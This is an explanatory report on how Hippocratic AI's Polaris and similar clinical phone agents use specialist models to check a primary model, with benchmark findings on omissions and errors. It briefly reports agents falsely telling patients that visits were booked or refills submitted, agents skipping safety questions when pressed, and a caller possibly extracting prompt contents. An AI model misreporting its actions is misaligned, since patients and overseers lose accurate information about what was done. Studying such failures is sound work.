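# Using several language models to check one another in clinical voice agents

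## What is a clinical voice agent, and why run several models on one call?

A clinical voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation with a patient for a health organisation, usually by phone. Older automated phone lines and chatbots follow a script written by programmers. Newer agents run on large language models, which compose each sentence during the call, so they can cope with a patient who answers out of order or asks an unexpected question. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) names Hippocratic AI, Hyro and Orbita among the companies that sell them.

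Much of the published detail comes from Hippocratic AI, a Californian company whose system, Polaris, puts several models on each call. A primary model writes what the patient hears. Specialist models support it, each trained or instructed to do one narrow task, such as comparing a stated dose with the prescription. The company calls this arrangement a constellation.

### One call, stage by stage

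Take a patient who went home last week after treatment for heart failure. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*, Hippocratic AI's first technical report, print a script for such a call. The agent confirms the patient's name and date of birth, goes through the medicines and their doses, and talks about salt and fluids. It then asks about breathlessness, chest pain, cough, swelling, how many pillows the patient sleeps on, and whether their weight has gone up by more than two pounds in a day or five in a week. (A failing heart lets fluid build up, which is the worry behind most of these questions.)

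Suppose the agent asks about the patient's water tablets and the patient says, with a pause in the middle, "Lasix, forty... twice a day." The system has to complete four stages before the patient hears a reply.

A clinical voice agent must first detect that the patient has finished speaking. Software tracks voice activity and treats a long enough silence as the end of the turn, so if the patient pauses after "forty", the agent can reply too early. Adams and colleagues call current turn detection fragile. Polaris starts processing when it detects silence and starts again if the patient continues speaking.

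Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The later stages work from that text, so if the recogniser writes "fourteen" for "forty", they all get "fourteen". The language model writes a reply using the transcript, the conversation so far and whatever the system has supplied from the medical record. Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio.

What the patient notices is the total delay. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, break it down like this:

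time to first audio = end-of-turn detection + final transcript + language model's first words + first synthesised sound + playback delay

Developers aim for a total response time under about a second. Speech detection and recognition typically take 150 to 300 milliseconds and synthesis another 100 to 200, which leaves roughly half a second for the language model. Any check that must finish before the agent replies has to fit within that half second too. Discharge follow-up calls often run past 60 turns, so the system repeats this process dozens of times with one patient.

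A voice agent can also be a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* rates such models as faster but typically weaker on clinical accuracy. The chain of separate stages is easier to check because it produces text that another model can read before the patient hears anything.

### What the agents do, and what "non-diagnostic" leaves out

The 2024 report lists general check-ins, reviews of whether patients take their medicines as prescribed, appointment details, preparation for procedures, diet reviews and the communication of lab results. Adams and colleagues add billing questions and insurance verification. Hippocratic AI has always described its work as non-diagnostic. Mukherjee and colleagues use that term for conversations that are not meant for diagnosis or clinical decisions. In an August 2026 statement, Hippocratic AI (2026) said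 its agents "do not diagnose or prescribe."

The agent may tell the heart-failure patient that a lab value is in the normal range, but it may not name the disease behind a new symptom or change the Lasix dose. It must still notice the symptom. According to the 2024 report, the agent should infer swollen ankles from "my shoes do not fit", then fluid retention, then worsening heart failure. A person or a system must then decide how urgent that is. Adams and colleagues put triage and medical advice in their high-risk tier, well above scheduling and billing, and note that software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease counts as a medical device. The agents they describe were on sale in 2025 without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

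The boundary between diagnostic and non-diagnostic work is also unclear in the company's own writing. In a table of workloads, Mukherjee and colleagues describe the discharge follow-up call as "Long-Horizon Diagnostic Dialogue", which is hard to reconcile with the official definition. Symptoms also come up in administrative calls, with patients mentioning at least one current symptom in 2.74% of Polaris scheduling calls. The "non-diagnostic" label limits what conclusions the agent may tell the patient, but it does little to prevent clinically dangerous situations from arising during calls.

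The company sets some limits of its own. In a November 2026 NEJM AI podcast, its chief executive, Munjal Shah, explained why he refuses to call the agent a nurse and described a hospice-related use in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed.

### Why divide the work?

The 2024 report divides the work between models because it sees their goals as competing. The primary model is tuned for fluency, rapport and bedside manner, while other models handle the tasks that demand high accuracy. Outside evidence suggests that these goals do conflict. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested five language models before and after training them on 3,667 real message pairs, with the replies rewritten to sound warmer but keep their content. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average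 across four question sets, and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models reached 11.9 points. Training two of the models towards a cold style did little or no damage, so the warmth itself looks like the cause.

The experiment used typed questions and models from 2024, and a developer who rewards warmth and accuracy together might avoid the loss of accuracy. It also had no second model, so it gives reason to worry about the primary model but doesn't show that specialist models would solve the problem. Still, patients who are both sad and mistaken are fairly common on discharge calls.

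Another reason to use several models is that calls can be long. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that long dialogue strains a model's attention, making drift and omissions more likely as the context grows, though they state this as a design principle rather than an experimental result. By turn 50, the primary model's context includes the script, the chart and the whole conversation, with any digressions. A specialist model that only has to match one drug against one list needs almost none of that.

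Narrow models are also easier to keep current. When a drug acquires a new warning, engineers can retrain or replace the medication model and leave the rest alone. A second check may also catch a mistake. The 2024 report gives the example of 40 mg of Lasix twice a day versus 80 mg once a day. The daily total is the same, so a check that only added up the milligrams would miss the difference. The report also describes two drawbacks. Specialists that raise false alarms add noise to the primary model's input, and two specialists can send it conflicting requests.

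A sceptic would instead improve a single model, give it the chart, the drug reference and the scheduling system as tools, and let it run the call. Work outside medicine lends this some support. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents that share one underlying model, and differ only in their instructions and tools, with a single agent that played all the parts in turn. Across benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, the single agent matched the teams at lower cost, since it did not have to reprocess the shared context for each role. It could match them because the same model, given the same instructions and text, behaves the same way whichever agent it is supposed to be.

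*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team arrangements with a single agent, all built on GPT-4.1. Debate between agents scored 9.67 points higher than the single agent on one coding test but 1.96 points lower on all ten benchmarks pooled, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process).

I̶t is hard to carry either result straight over to a phone call.

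Polaris uses differently trained models of several sizes, and Xu and colleagues say that their method cannot reproduce teams that mix different models. Their single agent also still performs every step, including review. The finding is therefore evidence against running separate copies of one model, but it doesn't settle whether a second pass is useful.

Hippocratic AI treats the leading reasoning models of early 2026 as unusable on live calls because they take more than three seconds to start speaking, so the strongest single model may not be an option. But the company has also made its own primary model much larger, from at most 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2024 to 671 billion in the November 2026 release. When a new version of Polaris does better than an old one, the improvement may come from the larger primary model as easily as from the specialists.

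### Four places for a checker

A checker is any model or program meant to catch another model's mistakes. It can work at four points, all of them useful in the heart-failure call.

- Before the primary model writes its reply, a medication specialist compares "Lasix, forty, twice a day" with the prescription and adds a note to the primary model's prompt: the chart has 80 mg once a day, so ask about it.
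- Between draft and speech, a reply gate reads the drafted reply and releases, revises or blocks it. Polaris has one for questions about insurance policies, where a model judges whether the retrieved policy text supports the draft and sends unsupported claims back for revision.
- Around an action, an action verifier compares what the agent says it did with the system of record. If the agent tells the patient that the clinic expects them on Thursday, the verifier looks in the scheduling system for a Thursday booking.
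- After the call, a model goes back over the full transcript and compares it with the record that the agent filled in along the way. It can pick up an answer that the patient gave ten minutes before the agent asked the question.

A checker that runs later has more information but can prevent less. One that runs after the call can review the entire conversation without time pressure, but the patient has already hung up, so any mistake has to be fixed by correcting the record or calling the patient back.

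### Specialisation and redundancy

Mukherjee and colleagues credit the safety of their design to "increased redundancy and specialization", as if these two different benefits were one. Specialisation means that each model does a different part of the work. Only the lab model looks up the last potassium result, so if it picks the wrong one, the error goes through. The dose check is redundant because the primary model and the medication model both do it, so a wrong dose reaches the patient only if both fail.

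With redundancy, if the primary model gets a dose wrong with probability *p* and the checker misses such an error with probability *q*, a wrong dose gets through with probability *p* × *q*. If *p* is one in a hundred and *q* is one in ten, that is one in a thousand. With specialisation alone, the probability is the specialist's own error rate, which may be lower than *p* but isn't reduced further by a second check.

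The checker's failure rate, *q*, is measured only on calls where the primary model went wrong, and those calls may be hard for the checker too. If the same misheard word misleads both models, *q* is close to 1 and the second check adds almost nothing.

Specialisation and redundancy need different evidence. A test in which a medication specialist beats a general model at medication questions supports specialisation. To support redundancy, researchers would have to count the errors that the primary model made and the checker caught, or run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed. Hippocratic AI reports results for its full constellation and for the primary model alone "to isolate the contribution of the specialist models." But removing all the specialists removes both the facts they supply and the checking they do, so the comparison doesn't show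 how much each contributes.

### From the first report to late 2026

The first Polaris report appeared in March 2024. Its conversational tests used more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians who posed as patients. By September of that year the agent was talking to real patients at WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, where it held nearly two million conversations in thirteen months, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. It eventually covered all of WellSpan's primary care practices, while the call centres had covered half. Many attempts did not end in a completed conversation. For example, of 11,000 patients due to hear about a normal mammogram, the agent reached 5,019 and finished the conversation with 2,734.

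Hippocratic AI announced Polaris 3.0 on 19 March 2025, and *Polaris 4* (Mukherjee, 2025) introduced the next version on 20 November. On 16 April 2026, the company launched a product that handles scheduling, lab results, billing and care instructions in a single conversation (Hippocratic AI, 2026). Earlier deployments had often given the agent one job per call. Polaris 5.0 followed on 30 April. In July, *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* (Pennic, 2026) reported that WellSpan would extend the agents across inpatient and outpatient care.

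Hippocratic AI's figures for total use have grown, but they are in different units. *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* cites 1.85 million patient "calls" in March 2025. For Polaris 5.0, Hippocratic AI (2026) cited more than 180 million patient "interactions", and by August the count had passed 250 million. Calls and interactions are probably not the same, since the abstract of the April 2026 paper lists more than 115 million interactions and more than 10 million calls separately. Presumably an interaction is smaller than a full call, or the larger number includes unanswered attempts. Use has still grown a great deal, though by less than comparing the headline numbers would suggest.

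The latest release, Polaris 6 Ultra, dates from 2 November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*, reports training data of more than 323 million patient "conversations" and 30 specialist models around the primary one. Polaris 6 Ultra plans its next sentence while the patient is still listening to the current one. This hides some of the delay, but a reply gate would have to check the answer sentence by sentence, with the first part already spoken.

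## Which mistakes on a call are the extra models meant to catch?

Mukherjee and colleagues built most of the Polaris specialists around a mistake that they expected a primary model to make on its own. Those mistakes, with a few that matter more now that agents book visits and fill in forms, look like this on a call:

- Accepting a wrong dose: a patient who should take one digoxin tablet a day sometimes takes a second "just to be safe", and the agent moves on.
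- Allowing an over-the-counter drug that the patient's condition rules out: a patient with stage 3b kidney disease mentions taking Sudafed, and the agent raises no objection.
- Confusing drug names: the patient means hydralazine, for blood pressure, and the agent discusses hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.
- Misjudging a lab value: a woman asks whether a haemoglobin of 16 is normal, and the agent says yes because it is normal for a man.
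- Missing a warning symptom: the patient says "my neck really hurts" and the agent treats it as a figure of speech.
- Skipping a required question: after eye surgery, the patient interrupts a question about redness and the agent never finishes it.
- Losing track in a call of 60 turns: after a long digression, the agent attaches an answer about swelling to the question about breathlessness.
- Inventing an appointment or a policy: the agent confirms Thursday at ten, and the scheduling system has no such booking.
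- Disclosing records before confirming identity: the patient's son picks up the phone and hears her test results.
- Writing a wrong record: the agent swaps two digits of a phone number, so the clinic's follow-up call reaches a stranger.

### Saying something wrong and leaving something out

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) told a woman that a haemoglobin level of 16 was normal, then gave the normal range for women as 12 to 15.5. A checker given the patient's sex can flag the first statement as false.

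Another test patient reported taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an antihistamine also used as a sleep aid, which is over the limit of 75 mg a day. GPT-4 described the drug as generally safe, suggested telling a doctor about any over-the-counter medicines, and moved on to blood sugar. A checker reading that reply line by line would find little to correct, even though the reply never mentions the overdose.

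Several of the ten mistakes can be either false statements or omissions. An agent might quote the wrong digoxin dose, or ignore a patient's mention of an extra tablet and say "Great, let's talk about your diet." An invented appointment is always a false statement, while a skipped question is always an omission and a missed symptom usually is.

### A scheduling call with something else in it

Omissions are especially easy to overlook when the call seems to be about something else. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a scheduling call with a woman who had recently fallen several times and hit her head. She felt severely weak and had osteoporosis, which makes bones break more easily, and a painful hip that she feared she had injured. She also had Crohn's disease with extreme bowel symptoms, side effects from her medicines, and signs of depression. These details came out in a tangled story about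 emergency visits and doctors who had not suited her.

An agent might treat this as an ordinary request. It would sympathise, find an opening next Tuesday, read back the date and book it. An action verifier would find the appointment in the scheduling system, and a reply gate would find no unsupported claim. Every sentence would be correct and the caller would get what she asked for, but she may have a broken hip or bleeding inside the skull and would wait several days for an office visit. To catch this, a checker would have to combine remarks from different parts of the call and assess whether a routine visit still makes sense.

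The Polaris agent transferred the woman to a staff member for more urgent evaluation. The paper does not report which model detected the risk, or whether the primary model would have detected it alone, so the call is not evidence that the extra models were needed.

About 27 in every 1,000 Polaris scheduling calls (2.74%) include a symptom. Many of those symptoms are presumably minor, and the company does not report how many calls needed urgent attention.

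Other developers' models have the same weakness. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon's health AI group, evaluated ten models in 1,200 text conversations each. Another model played the patient, and the agent could book visits, request refills and message doctors. Pass rates were 93% to 100% for completing the patient's request but 32% to 88% for triage, which covers asking enough about symptoms and recommending the right level of care.

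The agents did worst on routine requests from patients with complicated histories, such as a request to change pharmacy from a patient whose record shows suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms. Triage was also worse for patients who said little or played down their symptoms. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies.

Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded the conversations and also came first and second overall, which raises a concern about bias. Clinicians who graded a sample of the same conversations gave higher scores than the models did, by about half a point out of five on triage, so the true pass rates may be somewhat higher.

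### Why a missing sentence is hard to find

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can tell what someone has removed from a document. The models had difficulty, and the paper suggests this is because they work by attending to pieces of text, and a missing line leaves no text to attend to. Marking the gap with a placeholder helps, but nobody can do that on a live call because nobody knows where the gap is.

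In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge model detects errors in clinical notes. They took notes they had checked against the consultation transcript and made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering a fact. The judge then read the transcript and scored the notes. Counting ties as half, eight versions of the judge scored the flawed copy below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%.

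Telling the judge to look for missing information helped only a little, and so did asking it eight times. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether the note contained each one helped more. One method that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so even these methods missed most omissions. Omissions may be harder to catch than factual errors only for models. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught the two about equally often, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

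A phone call can be harder to check than a note. If the patient mentions a fall and the agent ignores it, a checker can use the transcript to assess whether the agent dealt with it. But the transcript may not mention falls at all if the agent never asks about them, and a checker can then find the gap only by comparing the call with a prepared list of required questions.

Interruptions often create gaps like this. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 calls between a deployed voice agent and patients who had had cataract surgery. In 20 of them, patient and agent talked over each other during a part of the call that mattered for safety. The study then simulated interruptions in text, using four models fast enough for phone use.

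When the patient cut off the question about eye redness with a "no", the models failed to ask it in full in 37% to 83% of trials. That "no" may answer a question the patient only half heard. When the patient said "okay, thanks" partway through an answer about light sensitivity, the models left out some of the required advice in 23% to 100% of trials. When the patient changed the subject, all four models left out some of the advice in all 30 trials. Of the 27 overlaps on the real calls, only 3 were abrupt changes of subject, while 17 were of the "okay, thanks" type.

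### What a checker has to see

A checker can catch a mistake only if it has the evidence that exposes it. In the table, "this sentence" means the patient's latest remark and the agent's reply, "yes" marks evidence the checker needs, and "sometimes" marks evidence it needs in some cases.

| Mistake | This sentence | Whole call | Patient's record | Booking system | Audio | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
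| Accepting a wrong dose | yes | sometimes | yes | | sometimes | |
| Allowing a ruled-out drug | yes | | yes | | | drugs to avoid, by condition |
| Confusing drug names | yes | sometimes | yes | | sometimes | drug dictionary |
| Misjudging a lab value | yes | | yes | | | normal ranges |
| Missing a warning symptom | yes | yes | sometimes | | sometimes | |
| Skipping a required question | | yes | | | | call script |
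| Losing track | | yes | | | | call script |
| Inventing an appointment | yes | | | yes | | |
| Inventing a policy | yes | | | | | policy text |
| Disclosing records too early | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Writing a wrong record | | yes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | the completed form |

A model could detect almost none of these mistakes from the agent's words alone. Even the haemoglobin answer, which was nearly self-contradictory, is wrong only because the patient is a woman.

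Checking for danger is also in some tension with the case for narrow specialists, which need little of the conversation. A model checking for danger needs all of it, because the caller may mention a fall at the start and weakness at the end. A checker that receives only recent turns would process the two complaints separately, and neither is remarkable on its own.

Most checkers read only the transcript, and even a perfect transcript loses the tone of voice. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examined frustration on 30 calls from a deployed clinical agent. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. Annotators heard frustration in 39 one-word turns, but each of five models working from the transcript flagged only 3 or 4 of them. Patients were frustrated in 13.0% of the turns that a transcript-based check confidently cleared, compared with 6.9% when a model listened to how they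 spoke. The sample is small and frustration is not a medical symptom, but pain is similarly hard to detect from a transcript when a patient answers "fine".

### How often single models make these mistakes

For Polaris, the most direct figures come from running the primary model without its specialists. Mukherjee and colleagues report these error rates, next to those of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024:

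| Task | GPT-4o | Polaris primary model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labs and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% |
| Medicines | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| Escalation to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% |
| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% |

The company used different methods for different tasks, so the ranking is rough. Even so, the primary model's error rates are highest for bookings and paperwork, well above those for medical facts. Medical specialist models alone would therefore not catch the most frequent errors.

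Pass rates for the ten models in *PatientAgentBench* also varied widely on these tasks, from 56% to 99% for clinical safety and from 58% to 98% for carrying out actions correctly. The weakest model often told patients that it had booked a visit or submitted a refill when it had done neither. The strongest models never did this, but some Claude-based agents repeatedly told a patient that the appointment was on 2 July when the system had booked 3 July. When the strongest models failed badly on safety, it was nearly always because they had left out the number of a crisis line for a patient in a mental health emergency. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trained a model to question patients, also found that its model's most common failure was leaving things out. The model sometimes didn't ask about current medicines or allergies, or didn't rule out an emergency.

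Phone agents outside medicine make similar mistakes. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) ran 3,300 calls with 11 voice agents and found that 10 of them sometimes said one thing and did another. One procedure required the agent to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents succeeded on 1 call in 33. A patient who says "just book me in" similarly pressures the agent to skip a screening question.

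These percentages don't measure how much harm a mistake does. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes that a missed red flag should be enough to stop a deployment, however good the average score. The proposal is untested, but it fits the scheduling call, where one missed combination of symptoms would outweigh any number of correctly booked visits.

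Some of these mistakes may not need a second model. Vatanparvar and colleagues rewrote one agent's instructions to include clinical screening and safety principles, and its pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every measure without changing the underlying model. Instructions helped much less with interrupted calls. Ellis and colleagues told their four models to resume after an interruption, but when the patient changed the subject, three still failed every time and the fourth failed in 90% of trials. They suggest, but have not yet tested, keeping a separate record of unfinished questions and advice. Polaris has had a checklist specialist with a similar role since 2024.

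## How do specialist models guide the model that talks to the patient?

In the first version of Polaris, the checklist specialist and all the other specialists guide the primary model by changing the text it reads before it writes its next sentence. They never speak to the patient themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues call this message passing, and their 2024 report describes it in Algorithm 1, a short program that runs once for every turn of the call.

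### One turn of Algorithm 1

A simplified version of the notation needs five symbols:

- *H* is the conversation so far, including what the patient has just said.
- *S* is the state of the call, a running record of where things stand, such as which parts of the script the agent has finished.
- *O* is what a specialist returns after reading the conversation.
- *T* is a list of tasks, which are short instructions for the next reply.
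- *r* is the reply that the patient hears.

One turn then has three steps:

each specialist: (*H*, *S*) → *O*

ordinary code: (*S*, every *O*) → new *S*, *T*

primary model: (*H*, new *S*, *T*) → *r*

The system first builds a separate prompt for each specialist and sends them all out before collecting any answers, so the specialists run in parallel. A prompt might not contain the whole call, because the 2024 models could take in only between 4,096 and 32,768 tokens. A 20-minute call at an ordinary speaking pace comes to about 4,000 tokens before anyone adds a chart or instructions. When a conversation outgrows the limit, a summarising model condenses the early turns and the system replaces them with the summary. If the patient mentioned a fall in the first minute and the summary left it out, later checks may miss it.

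Hippocratic AI trained the specialists to return named fields with values instead of prose. One field might hold the name of a drug, while a field for a dose can hold only CORRECT, HIGH or LOW, which needs no interpretation. The second step therefore doesn't require a language model. An ordinary program reads the fields, updates the state and writes the tasks. Engineers can test this program line by line and write a particular hospital's protocol into it.

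In the third step, the program combines the conversation, the updated state and the tasks into a new prompt for the primary model. The primary model writes its reply, and the program adds it to the history, ending the turn.

A specialist, as the report uses the term, often consists of several models. Usually, a detector reads every turn to check whether the specialist's subject has come up, and an evaluator does the harder work only when it has. The eight specialists the report describes contain thirteen models in total.

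### A second digoxin tablet

Digoxin, a heart drug, has a narrow margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one, so an accidental second tablet matters. In the report's example, a patient says that she takes her digoxin every morning but isn't always sure that she has, so she "might take another just to be safe." The report prints her words, the task that results and the agent's answer. Its description of the medication specialist supplies the steps in between:

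1. The medication detector reads the turn and returns a list with one drug on it, digoxin, along with the context in which the patient mentioned it.
2. The dosage evaluator compares what she said with the prescription in her record, which is 125 micrograms once a day, and returns HIGH.
3. The program turns that result into a task. The task states that the patient is taking more than the prescribed dose, gives the correct dose and frequency, and tells the primary model to instruct and educate her.
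4. The task goes into the primary model's prompt, next to the conversation and the current part of the script.
5. The primary model tells her to keep to one 125-microgram tablet a day, warns that regularly taking more could cause side effects, and asks how many tablets she takes each day.

The specialist's verdict determines whether the primary model raises the subject, and the numbers come from the record. The primary model only has to put two figures from its prompt into a kind sentence, without recalling the right dose of digoxin or doing any arithmetic.

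Three verdicts are rather few to cover mistakes that include errors of timing, strength, frequency and quantity. For example, none of the three neatly fits a test patient who took 80 mg of Lasix in the morning instead of 40 mg twice a day. Polaris still corrected the patient, presumably partly because a task can quote the full prescription. GPT-4, working alone, also corrected the patient.

The task also leaves out the digoxin patient's uncertainty. She said that she *might* take a second tablet, but the task states as fact that she is taking more than she should. The agent restores the uncertainty by ending with a question about how many tablets she takes each day. The task didn't include that question, so in this case the primary model improved on its instructions.

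To get training examples for the two medication models, the company had nurses pose as patients and make the mistakes that patients make, such as misreading a prescription or taking medicines at irregular times. It then swapped in synonyms, altered numbers and deleted details at random, so that the evaluator would learn to handle vague answers.

There may be no prescription for an over-the-counter drug, so the specialist checks the dose against drug labels and tables that physicians have approved. A patient who takes 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day is taking 4,800 mg, well over the 3,200 mg limit in the report's example, and the resulting task activates the escalation specialist. The safe maximum can depend on the patient's age and weight, the strength of the product and whether it is a tablet or a liquid. If any of this information is missing, the specialist has the primary model ask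 for it.

If the system can't match a drug name, it asks a series of clarifying questions, since the patient may have mispronounced the name or the speech recogniser may have garbled it. If the drug is in neither the record nor the approved tables, the system instructs the primary model to refer the patient to a clinician, so that the model doesn't improvise general advice.

### Lab values and the checklist

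The labs specialist checks every turn for a test result or a vital sign, extracts the value, and compares it with several ranges. For systolic blood pressure, the upper of the two numbers, the normal range is 90 to 120 and the plausible range is 60 to 250. A third range marks the values that may need a human's attention.

A reading of 125 is above normal but plausible, so the primary model receives the normal range and a note that the value is high. A reading of 190 is also plausible, but it falls outside the third range, so the escalation specialist decides whether to transfer the call. If the patient reports 500, the agent asks whether that was a mistake. This check catches large slips of the tongue and large transcription errors. It can't catch the error if the speech recogniser writes 115 when the patient said 150, because both values are plausible.

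The specialist adjusts the normal ranges for the patient's sex, age and medicines, and it can have the primary model ask whether a patient measured their glucose before or after eating. It also looks up earlier results. For example, when a patient asks about an A1C of 5.6% (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months), the task includes the last value on file, 7.2%.

The checklist specialist handles the script rather than the medical content. A call may have to cover dozens of items, and patients wander off the subject. While the primary model talks, the checklist model marks which items are complete. The program removes those from the primary model's prompt and adds the next ones from a queue, so the prompt stays short even when the questionnaire is long.

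When the two models disagree about whether a task is finished, Hippocratic AI's system lets the primary model decide when to move on, and the checklist specialist records the move. For example, the agent may have given a patient plenty of advice about breakfast, lunch and dinner, and the primary model is ready to move on, but the checklist specialist still classes the diet review as unfinished. If each waited for the other, the call would get stuck. The designers considered having both models write out their reasoning and reconcile it, but that would have taken too long for a phone call.

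This choice prevents the deadlock, but it also makes the specialist a much weaker safeguard against skipped questions than its name suggests. The specialist reminds the primary model of what is unfinished, which should help after a digression, but it doesn't hold the call at a question that the patient never properly answered. To make its job easier, the designers also had it track whole sections of the script, so a missed question about eye redness can go unnoticed once the primary model has moved on from that section.

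### No step inspects the reply

Algorithm 1 returns the primary model's reply as soon as the model has written it. No specialist and no rule reads it first.

That is hard to reconcile with the company's description of the design. The 2024 report says that specialists add a layer of safety by double-checking the main model's information. *Our Safety Focused Healthcare LLM is Now Patented*, Parikh's post about the company's first patent, likewise describes "multiple models that double-check the primary model". In Algorithm 1, however, the specialists mostly check the *patient's* statements against the record and pass the result to the primary model. They can also read the primary model's earlier replies, which are part of the history. If the agent misquotes the digoxin dose, the medication specialist could catch the error on the next turn, but by then the patient has heard the wrong dose and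 the call may be ending.

The 2024 report complicates this slightly near its end, where it describes a mode in which a specialist can pre-empt the primary model's reply by adding a task on the same turn. This would stop a reply that the primary model had begun without the specialist's information. But only a new task triggers the interruption, and the description doesn't mention a specialist reading the draft. If no specialist adds a task, a draft with an invented fact still reaches the patient.

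The safety of the design therefore depends on two events, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine. Take a mistake that the primary model would make if left alone. Let *d* be the probability that a specialist produces the right task, and *f* the probability that the primary model then carries it out. The system avoids the mistake with probability

*d* × *f*

If *d* and *f* are both 95%, their product is about 90%, so about one such mistake in ten still reaches the patient. Improving the specialists raises *d* but not *f*, so even a perfect specialist would lower that only to one in twenty.

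Hippocratic AI tries to improve *f* through training. It splits each practice call into one example per turn, because the tasks and the state change with every turn, and trains the primary model to produce the nurse's reply given the active tasks. Later, nurses rank several candidate replies with the active tasks in view. If none is acceptable, they write their own, which must also comply with the tasks. This training should make the primary model follow the tasks quite reliably, but the report doesn't give a separate figure for this. Its test scores for the whole system combine detection with compliance.

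Even in the report's own examples, the agent sometimes goes beyond its task. A patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, asks whether a TSH of 5.5 is normal. The agent's task is to tell her that the value is a little high, give the normal range, and mention that levothyroxine can lower TSH. The agent does all of this, but it also says that her thyroid might not be producing enough hormone, which no specialist model supplied. The addition is medically reasonable, but it comes close to the kind of diagnosis that the company says its agents don't make. The same freedom to add to the task produced the useful extra question about digoxin.

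The privacy specialist protects medical details without relying on the primary model to follow instructions. An instruction not to reveal those details before confirming identity could fail, since a determined caller might talk the model into revealing what its prompt contains, so the program leaves them out of the prompt. The primary model asks for the patient's name and date of birth without having the correct date, and forwards the answers to a second component, which compares them with a protected database. If they don't match, that component returns a failure message without private information, and after a few failed attempts the agent ends the call. The medical record is loaded into the primary model's prompt only after a match, so the model can't reveal a lab result before then, even if it fails to follow instructions.

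Most of the other specialists can't use this method. The agent can discuss identity without the patient's chart, but it must know the patient's digoxin dose to discuss it.

### When the messages themselves go wrong

Extra instructions can also cause harm. If the medication detector mistakes a passing remark for a report of an overdose, the agent may lecture a patient who is taking their medication correctly.

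The main remedy Mukherjee and colleagues describe for such false detections is to train the detector on varied data, including brand names, generic names, misspellings and phonetic variants, so that it can recognise a garbled drug name without reacting to everything that resembles one. Splitting the work also helps, because the dosage evaluator can still return CORRECT if the detector picks up a drug that the patient takes as prescribed. The specialist for hospital policies has a similar second stage, in which a search model compares anything detected as a policy question with the hospital's documents. If it finds nothing similar, it returns no text, and the primary model continues as normal. The 2024 report gives no rate of false detections, so it is hard to tell how well these remedies work.

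The agent can often combine two specialists' contributions in one answer. For example, a patient who takes dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, and asks about an A1C of 5 needs to hear both the lab range and the drug's effect. Conflicting tasks are harder to handle. In one practice call, a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blames last night's miso soup. The labs specialist adds a task to give him the normal ranges and tell him both numbers are high. The escalation specialist adds a task to tell him that the agent has noted his high blood pressure and will inform his care team. These tasks conflict because one calls for an explanation of the numbers and the other for an acknowledgement and a promise.

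The primary model, rather than the program, decides which specialist's guidance takes priority. Physicians and nurses labelled examples of guidance from several specialists with the most appropriate reply, and from these the model learned to give the escalation specialist priority. According to the report, this stage of training was the hardest part of building the conversational agent.

In the miso soup call, the agent promises to pass the matter on and agrees that salty food can temporarily raise blood pressure. It then moves to the next topic without telling the patient that 140 over 90 is above the normal range. The report presents this response as safe and informed. It is safe in that the care team should hear about the reading, but the patient never received the labs specialist's information, and the agent's agreement supported his own comforting explanation.

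A fixed rule in code, such as dropping all other tasks when an escalation task is present, would be more predictable. It would also discard compatible information, such as the normal range in this call. Training lets the primary model combine tasks, but nobody can tell in advance how it will handle a combination that wasn't in its training data. Eight specialists can form 28 pairs, and thirty can form 435. Most of those pairs will rarely conflict, but clinicians can hardly label good examples of every pair that might.

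Once the agent has corrected the digoxin dose and the patient has moved on to her diet, leaving the correction task in the prompt is distracting and may make the agent repeat itself. The program therefore deletes old tasks, using rules of thumb that the report doesn't specify. The report compares this to garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unused memory in a computer program. If the patient interrupts and the task is deleted too soon, the agent may never deliver the correction. Algorithm 1 has no step to confirm that the agent has carried out a task before the program removes it.

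The fourth problem comes from pauses. When a patient says "Lasix, forty" and stops to think, Polaris has already begun processing a single dose of 40 mg. If the chart has 80 mg once a day, the evaluator could return LOW. When the patient adds "twice a day", the system restarts with the longer sentence. The specialists have to restart along with the primary model. Otherwise, the agent would respond to the full sentence while following an instruction based on only the first part.

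### What the 2026 version adds

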